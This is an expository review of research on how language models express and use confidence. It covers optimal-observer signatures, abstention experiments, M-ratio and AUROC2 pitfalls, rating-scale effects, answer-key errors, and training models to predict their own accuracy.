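The folded X did not appear when Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured objects. The questions were about whether two groups had equal numbers of objects, or whether a certain kind of object was present. Each slope in the table is the change in the answer-logit difference per standard deviation of image clarity.

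| Model and question | AUROC, blur alone | AUROC, blur and answer-logit difference | Slope when right | Slope when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, equal numbers | 0.67 | 0.73 | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Gemini, equal numbers | 0.63 | 0.70 | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, object present | 0.77 | 0.83 | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini, object present | 0.67 | 0.70 | +0.62 | +0.14 |

Kumaran and colleagues write that the slope for wrong answers was never negative, although the slope they report for Gemini's comparison of numbers is slightly below zero. None of these slopes shows the clear fall that the folded X requires.

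The answer-logit difference still helped to predict correctness, but the evidence from Qwen is weaker than it looks. Because Qwen answered "yes" too readily, the analysis included only questions whose right answer was "yes". This made every "yes" right and every "no" wrong, so a logit difference that was merely larger for "yes" answers than for "no" answers would also predict correctness. Gemini's results are more convincing because the right answer was "yes" for some of its questions and "no" for others.

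Kumaran and colleagues don't regard the missing folded X as a failure. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the scenes have no known Δ from which to derive an optimal observer's confidence. The models might also rely on irrelevant information, ignore relevant information or combine the evidence badly, and these data can't distinguish between those possibilities. This defence is reasonable for blurred scenes, but it doesn't cover Gemma 3's flat line on the contrast task, where the researchers controlled Δ. Although they call that result neutral, the model of the observer predicts a fall, so the result should count at least slightly against the theory.

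### An abstention experiment with a poor threshold

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the answer-logit difference predicts what a model does with its answer. They showed Qwen its earlier contrast judgements, along with the images, and asked it to either give each answer to the user or abstain. They told it to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct, "although this will disappoint the user".

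| Qwen's answers | Share of all answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 12.3% | 99.95% |
| Withheld | 87.7% | 91.2% |
| All | 100% | 92.2% |

The paper calls this behaviour near-optimal, which is a fair description of the ordering, since almost all the answers Qwen gave were correct. The answer-logit difference predicted abstention better than stimulus strength did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.80), and choosing which answers to give strictly by the size of this difference would have raised their accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

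However, it's easy to find a few safe answers when 92% of all answers are right. Qwen's decisions agreed with the strict rule on 91.6% of trials, but two unrelated policies that each abstained 87.7% of the time would agree on 78%. If the rule abstained as often as Qwen did, about a third of Qwen's answers would not be among those with the largest differences.

The threshold was far from optimal. In the standard model, an optimal observer with Qwen's accuracy would withhold only about 4% of its answers under a 60% rule. For a user whose threshold is 60%, the penalty is 0.6 for showing a wrong answer and 0.4 for withholding a right one, on the scale used earlier for accepting and rejecting answers. Qwen's policy incurs a total penalty of 320 per 1,000 answers, compared with 47 if it never abstained.

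Kumaran and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test the threshold. They picked 60% because Qwen output almost everything under more permissive prompts and withheld almost everything under stricter ones. But this pattern also suggests that Qwen treated the instruction as a general call for caution rather than as a probability to compare with its own.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence causes abstention, rather than only predicting it, by changing the confidence directly. They took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity on other questions. The model abstained less often when they added the difference and more often when they subtracted it. Most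 of the effect came from a shift in confidence between the real answers and the option to abstain, and a smaller part came from a change in the rule that turned confidence into a decision.

### When the signatures mislead

An optimal observer can fail to show the folded X when the categories overlap. Adler and Ma showed this in a separate 2018 paper on the limitations of such signatures, and Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge it. In the tilted-shapes experiment described earlier, for instance, a shape from the left-tilting category can tilt right. An observer who sees that shape perfectly will confidently assign it to the wrong category.

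If the two categories have average tilts of −1 and +1 and a spread of 1, the optimal observer's average confidence is as follows.

| Noise in the measurement | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (poor visibility) | 69% | 63% |
| 0 (perfect visibility) | 87% | 71% |

Better visibility raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, although every report is the exact posterior.

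Kumaran and colleagues reply that their contrast, size and shape tasks avoid this problem because their categories don't overlap. If the right-hand patch has more contrast, "right" is always correct, so only noise or bias can cause an error. This answers the objection that an optimal observer might fail the test, but it doesn't show whether a suboptimal observer could pass.

A system with a simple response bias can show all four signatures without being optimal. For example, a system might measure two circles without noise but answer "below" only if the lower circle is larger by more than 1 unit, with confidence that grows with the distance between its evidence and this cut-off. If the lower circle is larger by 0.5, the system wrongly answers "above", and its evidence is 0.5 from the cut-off. If the lower circle is larger by 0.9, the answer is still wrong, but the evidence is only 0.1 from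 the cut-off. Confidence in errors therefore falls as the stimulus gets stronger. If the upper circle is larger by 0.5, the answer "above" is right and the evidence is 1.5 from the cut-off, so confidence also predicts correctness at fixed difficulty. An optimal observer with the same measurements would never make a mistake.

Some models had biases large enough to matter. In the size task, Qwen was equally likely to give either answer when the lower circle was larger by 0.080 units. That shift was almost as large as the 0.090-unit range over which its rate of "below" answers rose from 25% to 75%. On the contrast task, Gemma 4 had a shift of 0.043 and a range of 0.038. Gemma 3 had little bias on the contrast task, with a shift of 0.010 and a range of 0.099, and this was the only combination of model and task without a folded X.

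Bias can't explain every result. For the shape task, Kumaran and colleagues placed the boundary between angular and round at the point where each model's answers switched from one to the other. This removed nearly all the bias, and the folded X still appeared in all three models. But an "error" in that task is only an answer that departs from how the model usually classifies shapes.

For these reasons, Adler and Ma preferred to compare complete models of confidence. They argued that finding a signature, or failing to find one, gives an uncertain amount of evidence about how an observer computes its confidence.

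### Posterior probability or raw evidence?

Even if an unbiased observer shows all four signatures, its confidence may be the strength of its evidence, |x|, rather than its probability of being right. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues explain in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2015) why the two are impossible to tell apart when the evidence is a single number. At d' = 2, for example, reporting high confidence whenever |x| exceeds 0.69 is the same as reporting it whenever the probability of being right exceeds 80%.

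The two accounts make different predictions when the reliability of the evidence changes. *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) gives the example of an observer that keeps its cut-off for high confidence at 1 on tasks of different difficulty.

| d' | Odds of being right at a cut-off of 1 | Probability | Cut-off that keeps the odds at 2.7 |
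|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.5 |

An observer who reports a probability must move the cut-off between tasks, as in the last column. An observer who reports raw evidence keeps the same cut-off, so "high confidence" means something different on each task.

To find out which people do, Xue and colleagues analysed three experiments, each with 20 participants who judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right. The patches had three levels of contrast. In the first experiment, participants had to notice the difficulty for themselves. In the second, a cue indicated it before each trial. In the third, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials at a time, and participants learned after every answer whether they were right.

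To measure how far the cut-offs moved between the hardest and easiest conditions, the researchers divided the difference between the two values by their sum. A score of zero means the cut-offs did not move.

| Experiment | Change in the evidence needed | Change in the log odds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty not announced | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Difficulty announced | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Difficulty constant, with feedback | 0.19 | 0.51 |

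People mostly kept their cut-offs fixed in terms of evidence, even when they knew how hard the task was. Xue and colleagues fitted eight pairs of models to each experiment, and in every pair the raw-evidence model fitted better than the probability-based one. With practice, people moved towards the optimum. In the second half of the third experiment, the scores were 0.47 for evidence and 0.52 for log odds, so by then the two cut-offs moved almost equally.

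The results for people may also depend on how they respond. Aitchison and colleagues gave participants two separate pieces of evidence in each trial, which makes it possible to distinguish confidence based on a probability from confidence based on simpler rules. Participants' reports mostly fitted the optimal model when they answered first and rated their confidence afterwards, but only about half of participants fitted it when they gave the answer and the rating in a single response. Xue and colleagues' participants also gave both at once, which may have made them look less like optimal observers.

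The question is still open for language models. Kumaran and colleagues concede that their signatures can't distinguish a posterior from raw evidence, because changing stimulus strength also changed how reliable the evidence was. They propose varying the two separately. For example, an answer-logit difference of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence. If the logit difference reflects a true posterior, answers with a difference of 2 should be right 88% of the time on both clear and degraded images, whereas if it reflects raw evidence, they should be right less often on the degraded ones.

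The distinction is less clear for a language model than for a person. Xue and colleagues suggest that in a neural network, "raw evidence" means the output of the last layer, before any conversion to probabilities or log odds. In a language model, the difference between two outputs of the last layer already equals the log odds the model assigns to the two answers. Researchers still have to test whether those odds are equally accurate at every level of reliability.

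### Verbal confidence is a separate signal

A model that answers directly normally gives whichever answer has the higher logit, so the answer-logit difference determines the answer much as x does in the theory. The orderly behaviour of this difference is evidence that the model's answers depend on graded evidence, but not that the model can report how strong that evidence is.

Verbal confidence seems to come from a different process. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B at different points in the text. The model's stated confidence changed when they altered activity at the line break straight after the answer, but not when they altered it just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first token. When they replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a question on which Gemma had low confidence,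 its stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

Together, six token-probability measures explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's verbal confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Gemma therefore appears to assess its answer after writing it, before being asked how confident it is.

A second assessment of an answer could improve on the first by catching mistakes. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found little sign of this in four models that answered without reasoning. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC2 of 0.62 to 0.80. Confidence stated as one of ten verbal labels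 did worse, at 0.53 to 0.65, but it usually predicted the later decision to abstain much better than it predicted correctness.

Verbal confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it contained only an estimate of correctness. Suppose an optimal observer with d' = 2 abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly (AUROC 1) but predicts correctness less well (AUROC 0.80).

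To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for, and the part of token probabilities that verbal confidence could account for. The table shows the median AUROC of what was left of each measure.

| Remaining signal | Predicting abstention | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence without the part shared with token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |
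| Token probabilities without the part shared with verbal confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The information found only in verbal confidence thus did not help predict whether an answer was correct, but it did help predict whether the model would stand by it. Kumaran interprets verbal confidence as a sign of readiness to commit to an answer. But the model read the same question and answer when it rated its confidence and when it later decided whether to stand by the answer, so something less specific, such as a preference for familiar names, could have influenced both.

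Activity inside Gemma 4 31B fits either explanation. Just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, this activity predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, but with an AUROC of only 0.66 whether the answer was correct.

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on up to four sets of questions each. Verbal confidence again usually predicted abstention better than correctness. But the comparison with token probabilities changed, with verbal confidence predicting correctness better in four of the seven cases where those probabilities were available. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its written steps, so the probability of the final answer captures only a small part of it. This also makes it harder to tell what else verbal confidence contains, because much of the evidence about correctness may remain after the part shared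 with token probabilities is removed.

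## When a measured gap shows poor self-assessment

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp were equally good at telling whether a sentence's tone was positive or negative, but GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.86 and DeepSeek's was 0.69. This gap shows that DeepSeek is worse at judging its own answers only if six assumptions hold for both models.

1. The standard evidence model, with two normal distributions of equal spread, describes them.
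2. The answer and the confidence rating draw on the same evidence.
3. The rating loses none of the model's internal confidence.
4. The questions are about equally difficult.
5. The models make enough mistakes to show how they rate them.
6. The answer key and the scoring are right and treat the models alike.

If any of these is false, a gap can appear, grow or vanish without any difference in self-assessment.

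### Does the evidence model fit?

An optimal observer can have an M-ratio far from 1 if its evidence doesn't follow normal distributions. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and two independent clues, the first of which is right 80% of the time. If the second clue is no more reliable than the first, the observer can't do better than to follow the first clue, and it should be more confident when the second agrees.

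| Reliability of second clue | Confidence if the clues agree | Confidence if they disagree | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 73% | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 90% | 63% | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | 1.68 | 2.73 | 1.6 |

Every report in the table is the exact posterior, so the observer's self-assessment is perfect in each row. The M-ratio varies because the standard model implies a particular mixture of strong and weak evidence at 80% accuracy, and the clues have a different mixture. Unequal spreads, or possibilities that the experimenter did not offer, can also make the standard model's results misleading.

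In this example, comparing the observed ratings with the standard model's predictions wouldn't reveal a poor fit, because the observer uses only two ratings and the model can reproduce their frequencies exactly. The check works better with more levels of confidence, provided that the system uses them.

A language model probably combines many weak cues, so its evidence should be smoother than evidence from two clues. In the latest version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, normal distributions described the confidence of right and wrong answers well for all four models. But the spread for wrong answers was 0.78 times the spread for right ones in Mistral-7B and 1.18 times in Llama-3-8B-Base. Although these spreads aren't for two kinds of stimulus, they show that models can depart from equal spread in different ways, so comparing two models doesn't cancel the error.

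### Checking an answer before or after giving it

Researchers have traditionally taken an M-ratio above 1 as a sign that confidence used information that the answer did not. Rahnev warns against assuming this. In the last row of the table, for example, the ratio is 1.6 even if the observer had both clues from the start.

Extra evidence after the answer can raise the ratio. Suppose the second clue is right 95% of the time. One system answers from the first clue, then reads the second before rating its confidence, while another reads both before it answers.

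| When the system reads the second clue | Accuracy | Confidence reports | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After answering | 80% | 99% or 17% | 1.68 | 5.02 | 3.0 |
| Before answering | 95% | 99% or 83% | 3.29 | 2.73 | 0.8 |

Both systems use the same clues and report exact posteriors. The one that checks before answering makes a quarter as many mistakes but has a much lower M-ratio, so someone who chose between them by M-ratio would pick the less accurate system.

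Timing and reasoning complicate the comparison of GPT-5 with DeepSeek. Servajean and Servajean ran GPT-5 with its default reasoning effort and DeepSeek without reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning could have exposed doubts that lowered its confidence without changing its answer. The M-ratios compare the models in those settings, and DeepSeek might do better with reasoning.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking for the answer and the rating together, with no reasoning in between. The source of the information may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to trust. Accuracy and AUROC2 are better measures for that purpose, since the M-ratio measures efficiency and can be lower when a system uses its evidence early.

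### What the rating scale loses

A system can have good internal confidence and report it badly. An optimal observer with d' = 2 that reports "high" when its confidence exceeds 80% and "low" otherwise has an M-ratio of 1. If it randomly swaps the two words in one report out of ten, the ratio falls to 0.79, even though its internal confidence hasn't changed.

Language models have trouble with the most common confidence scale, 0–100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Each prompt asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence rating, from no confidence at the bottom of the scale to absolute certainty at the top.

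On the 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, on 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those.

The preference for round numbers persisted on unusual scales. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of five, compared with 94% on the usual scale. When it ran from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports fell well outside the permitted range. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made the models' reports cluster closer to the top rather than spread over the remaining numbers. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3% of the range.

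Dai and Wang then varied the number of steps and added Llama-3-8B as a seventh model. These are the M-ratios they report, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
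| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, and Dai and Wang recommend it. Its advantage over the 0–100 scale also held for the two models they tried at higher temperatures and for GPT-5.2 with different prompt wordings. If this advantage is real, the choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of model, since Maverick on the 0–100 scale scores below Scout on the 0–20 scale.

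But the M-ratios are weaker evidence than the clustering. Dai and Wang calculate both d' and meta-d' from how well the same confidence data separate the same right and wrong answers, using a different cut-off for each. Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios for factual questions because of the same circularity.

The cut-offs are another problem. One of them counts a report as high if it exceeds 90% of the scale's range, which means only 10 on the 0–10 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and 91 or above on the 0–100 scale. A model that is 95% sure could therefore move between "high" and "low" just because the scale changed.

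The apparent gain in calibration depends on how the answers are binned. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the 0–20 scale lowered the expected calibration error from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal numbers of answers in each bin, so most of the improvement came from the position of the bin edges.

If a model loses information when it states its confidence as a number, whether that loss counts as poor self-assessment depends on the purpose of the comparison. A user who sees only the number is affected by the loss whatever its source. A researcher who wants to know what the model could have reported should compare the number with a second signal, such as token probabilities for the same answers, and ask for confidence on more than one scale.

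### Mixing easy and hard questions

Most benchmarks contain questions of very different difficulty, and this alone can make confidence look efficient. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example. Half the images in an experiment are invisible, so people guess and get 50% right, and the other half are so clear that everyone gets 100% right. Anyone can give low confidence to the invisible images and high confidence to the clear ones. If every image were moderately difficult, overall accuracy could still be 75%, but people would find it much harder to pick out their mistakes.

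A less extreme mixture has a large effect too. Suppose half the questions are hard, with a d' of 1 and 69% accuracy, and half are easy, with a d' of 3 and 93% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 81%, which the standard analysis treats as a single d' of 1.77. An optimal observer rates its confidence "high" when it exceeds 90%. A second observer gives the same answers but rates its confidence "high" on every easy question and "low" on every hard one.

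| | M-ratio, hard questions | M-ratio, easy questions | M-ratio, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal observer | 1 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Observer that only recognises easy questions | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

The second observer cannot tell which of its answers are wrong within either the hard questions or the easy ones, yet it looks almost optimal when the two sets are mixed.

Rahnev and Fleming found the effect in data from 31 people who judged contrast in an experiment that continually adjusted it to keep each person right about 71% of the time. The researchers compared scores from each person's most common contrast level with scores from all levels combined. Average d' hardly differed, but using all levels raised the M-ratio by 0.18 and AUROC2 by 0.03. The increase was larger for people who saw more varied contrasts, and differences in the number of trials did not explain it.

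Noise that affects only the confidence rating may explain part of the rise in the M-ratio. Varying the stimulus makes the evidence more variable, which lowers both d' and meta-d'. But meta-d' already includes the confidence noise, so it falls by a smaller proportion than d', and the ratio rises. In a correction to their paper, Rahnev and Fleming wrote that this mechanism cannot explain the rise in AUROC2 or in meta-d' itself.

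*Measuring metacognitive performance* points out that mixing difficulty levels may not raise everyone's score equally when the procedure gives different people different mixtures, which can make comparisons unfair. Giving every language model the same questions avoids this problem, but those questions can still vary widely in difficulty for one model and little for another. An optimal observer with a d' of 1.77 on every question has the same overall accuracy as the optimal observer in the table, but its M-ratio is 1 instead of 1.40.

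Rahnev and Fleming recommend using one difficulty level or, failing that, scoring each level separately. For a benchmark, researchers could group questions by how often other models answer them correctly. Because mixing difficulty levels tends to raise the M-ratio, a ratio near 1 on a mixed benchmark is poor evidence of efficiency. A ratio well below 1 is still fairly good evidence of a shortfall if the other assumptions hold.

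### Too few errors

A system that is right 99% of the time makes about five mistakes in 500 questions, but another set of 500 could easily produce one or ten. With five errors, moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers AUROC2 by 0.20.

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), a model had to say after each answer whether it would keep or withdraw it. Its score is the share of its wrong answers that it withdrew minus the share of its right answers that it withdrew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +93 points on a task about comparing magnitudes, the most striking result in the study. But it got 97.7% of the 88 questions right, so it made only two errors. To reach +93, it must have withdrawn both errors and about 6 of its 86 right answers. If it had kept one of the errors, its score would have been +43. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the task, so its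 score is undefined.

At 99% accuracy, a researcher needs about 10,000 questions to collect 100 errors. At 80% accuracy, 500 are enough, so making the questions harder usually takes less work than adding more of them. It is better to make the whole test harder than to add a block of hard questions to an easy test. Nearly all the errors would come from that block, and a model could score well merely by recognising which questions belonged to it.

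### Errors in the answer key

More questions don't help if some labels in the answer key are wrong. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and an optimal observer has a d' of 3.24, the value for both GPT-5 and DeepSeek on the tone task. If the observer says "high" only when its confidence exceeds 99%, its measured M-ratio is 0.73. If the cut-off is 90%, the measured M-ratio is 0.92.

Right answers mislabelled as errors distort the M-ratio more when the cut-off for "high" confidence is strict, because almost no genuine error would exceed it. Two optimal systems with the same labels can therefore get different M-ratios just because their cut-offs differ. If the labels on the tone task were this unreliable, they could account for much of both models' shortfall and possibly for some of the difference between them.

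Scoring errors can also affect some models more than others. The automatic scorer in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Dai and Wang's results may have a related problem, since they report that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of GSM8K problems, although much older models score above 90%.

The best way to catch grading mistakes is to check the system's apparent errors by hand, starting with those it was most confident about. If a system is right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers, about 95% of random mistakes in the answer key will make a right answer look wrong, so this check can find nearly all of them. When questions are open-ended, the scorer may also accept wrong answers, so researchers should check a sample of the accepted answers.

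### What a comparison across tasks can support

The same assumptions apply when researchers compare one system's self-assessment on different tasks. Cacioli's battery has 524 questions in six areas, including learning, social reasoning and attention. Cacioli gave each question once to each of 20 models and found that 12 behaved differently from one area to another. Sonnet's score ranged from +8 points on learning to +93 on magnitudes. GLM-5's ranged from 0 on confidence calibration to +59 on social reasoning, where it made only five errors.

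The score suits the study's practical question of whether a model acts on its doubts. It is less suitable for comparing self-assessment, because it depends on both d' and how cautious the model is. Cacioli labels a model "blanket confidence" if it keeps at least 95% of its answers and "selective" if its score is at least +15. An optimal observer with d' = 2 could receive either label.

| Withdraws answers when confidence is below | Answers kept | Score |
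|---|---|---|
| 52% | 98% | +5 |
| 60% | 90% | +21 |
| 90% | 48% | +43 |

Each model has to choose its own threshold for keeping or withdrawing an answer because the prompt doesn't specify the penalty for a mistake.

One part of the battery does state how answers are scored. A right answer earns full credit, a right answer after a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter, so answering without a hint has the highest expected credit whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Sonnet answered 98.6% of these questions without a hint, and its average credit was 0.91. Cacioli describes it as a model that monitors its answers but doesn't regulate its behaviour, though answering almost everything directly was probably close to the best policy.

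The battery's main reported finding is that more accurate models are worse at monitoring themselves, but the same paper gives a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and the average score, which suggests almost no relationship. The paper also cites the reversed ranking in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* as support, but a later correction to that study undermined the ranking. The clearest result, which doesn't depend on a fine comparison, is that DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on the first five tasks, although nearly all of them were right.

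Changes in how a model runs might also alter its profile. One such change is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 factual questions at about 5 bits per weight and at 16 bits per weight.

| Subject | d', 5 bits | d', 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC2, 5 bits | AUROC2, 16 bits |
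|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Geography | 0.41 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| History | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Arts | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Arts went from the lowest M-ratio to the highest, while the order by AUROC2 stayed the same. Cacioli concludes that quantisation changes the M-ratio profile and that AUROC2 is the safer measure.

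The M-ratios can't support the first conclusion. The questions are open-ended, so the study had to derive d' from confidence and correctness, a method that Cacioli later rejected. Every d' is also below the minimum of 1 that Rahnev recommends. The profile across subjects also changed between question sets, even though the precision was about 5 bits for both. Science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects on an earlier set, at 0.79, but the highest on the new one.

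Because of that unstable earlier result, Cacioli trained the model to be more confident in its correct answers to science questions. The training doubled the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers in that subject, but meta-d' did not improve.

AUROC2 is the better choice here, but its perfect stability is partly luck. At 16 bits, History and Geography differed by only 0.004, far less than the sampling error with several hundred questions per subject.

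The corrected version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* provides firmer evidence of a difference between subjects. Metacognitive information, a measure that does suit open-ended questions, was lowest in science and technology for all four models. But when every model does worst in the same subject, the cause may be the questions, which might be more uniform in difficulty, for instance, or have less reliable answer keys. A difference between tasks is better evidence about a particular model when other models don't show it on the same questions, as with Mistral's unusually high M-ratio for judging tone.

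### Can training teach a model to know itself?

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten fairly small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the trained version had to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right option. The test questions came from topics absent from its training.

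The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. This somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the researchers asked the models to state their confidence before training but read it from a probe, a small added component, afterwards.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency. If H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options,

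consistency = 1 − H / ln(M)

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 on that question but a consistency of 0.88.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across all the data, predictions were closer to accuracy for questions similar to the training questions and closer to consistency for unfamiliar ones. The models learned to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy.

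Yax and colleagues call the tracking of consistency "first-person" metacognition because it uses the model's own state. They compare the tracking of accuracy to "third-person" knowledge, since an outsider who had seen the model's results could also learn which kinds of question it gets wrong. By this account, the model's most accurate predictions, which are on familiar questions, require the least self-knowledge.

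Even consistency might partly reflect the difficulty of the question. Questions that one model answers inconsistently may also get inconsistent answers from most similar models, and a predictor could learn to recognise such questions from their wording. In the earlier example, the observer reached an M-ratio of 0.97 just by recognising easy questions. A better test would train a second model, with different knowledge, to predict the first model's accuracy from the same questions and results. It would be evidence of self-knowledge if the first model predicted its own accuracy better than the second did, especially on questions of equal difficulty. Equal performance would mean that the first model's predictions don't require special access to itself.

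The experiments show that a large gap may have little to do with self-assessment. Yax and colleagues argue that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with nothing inside it to distinguish the two. An internal-evidence observer would then be just as confident in the error, and only new information, such as feedback on similar questions, could help. The arithmetic results fit this view, because training on similar questions let the models predict even their consistent mistakes.

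### What to report

To judge a comparison, a reader needs to know which optimal observer sets the standard, how the researchers obtained confidence, how well the system did on the task and how many errors it made. The main score needs an uncertainty interval, and a second measure with different weaknesses helps show whether the result depends on the method. Here are two of the results above in this form.

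| | GPT-5 judging tone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 comparing magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal observer | Standard two-way model with the same d' | None |
| Confidence signal | Rating from 1 to 5, given with the answer | Keep or withdraw, after the answer |
| Type 1 performance | d' = 3.24 | 97.7% correct |
| Number of errors | About 1,000 | 2 |
| Main score (95% interval) | M-ratio 0.86 (0.82 to 0.89) | +93 points (about +9 to +93) |
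| Second measure | AUROC2 of 0.87 | Whether the model would bet on its answer |

Sonnet's interval accounts only for chance variation in the two errors. Two withdrawals out of two are compatible with any underlying withdrawal rate from 16% to 100%.

When two systems answer the same questions, the most useful interval is the one for the difference between their scores. Researchers can calculate it by repeatedly drawing a random set of questions, with replacement, and scoring both systems on each set. This accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for a mistake in the answer key or an unsuitable evidence model, which would affect every set.
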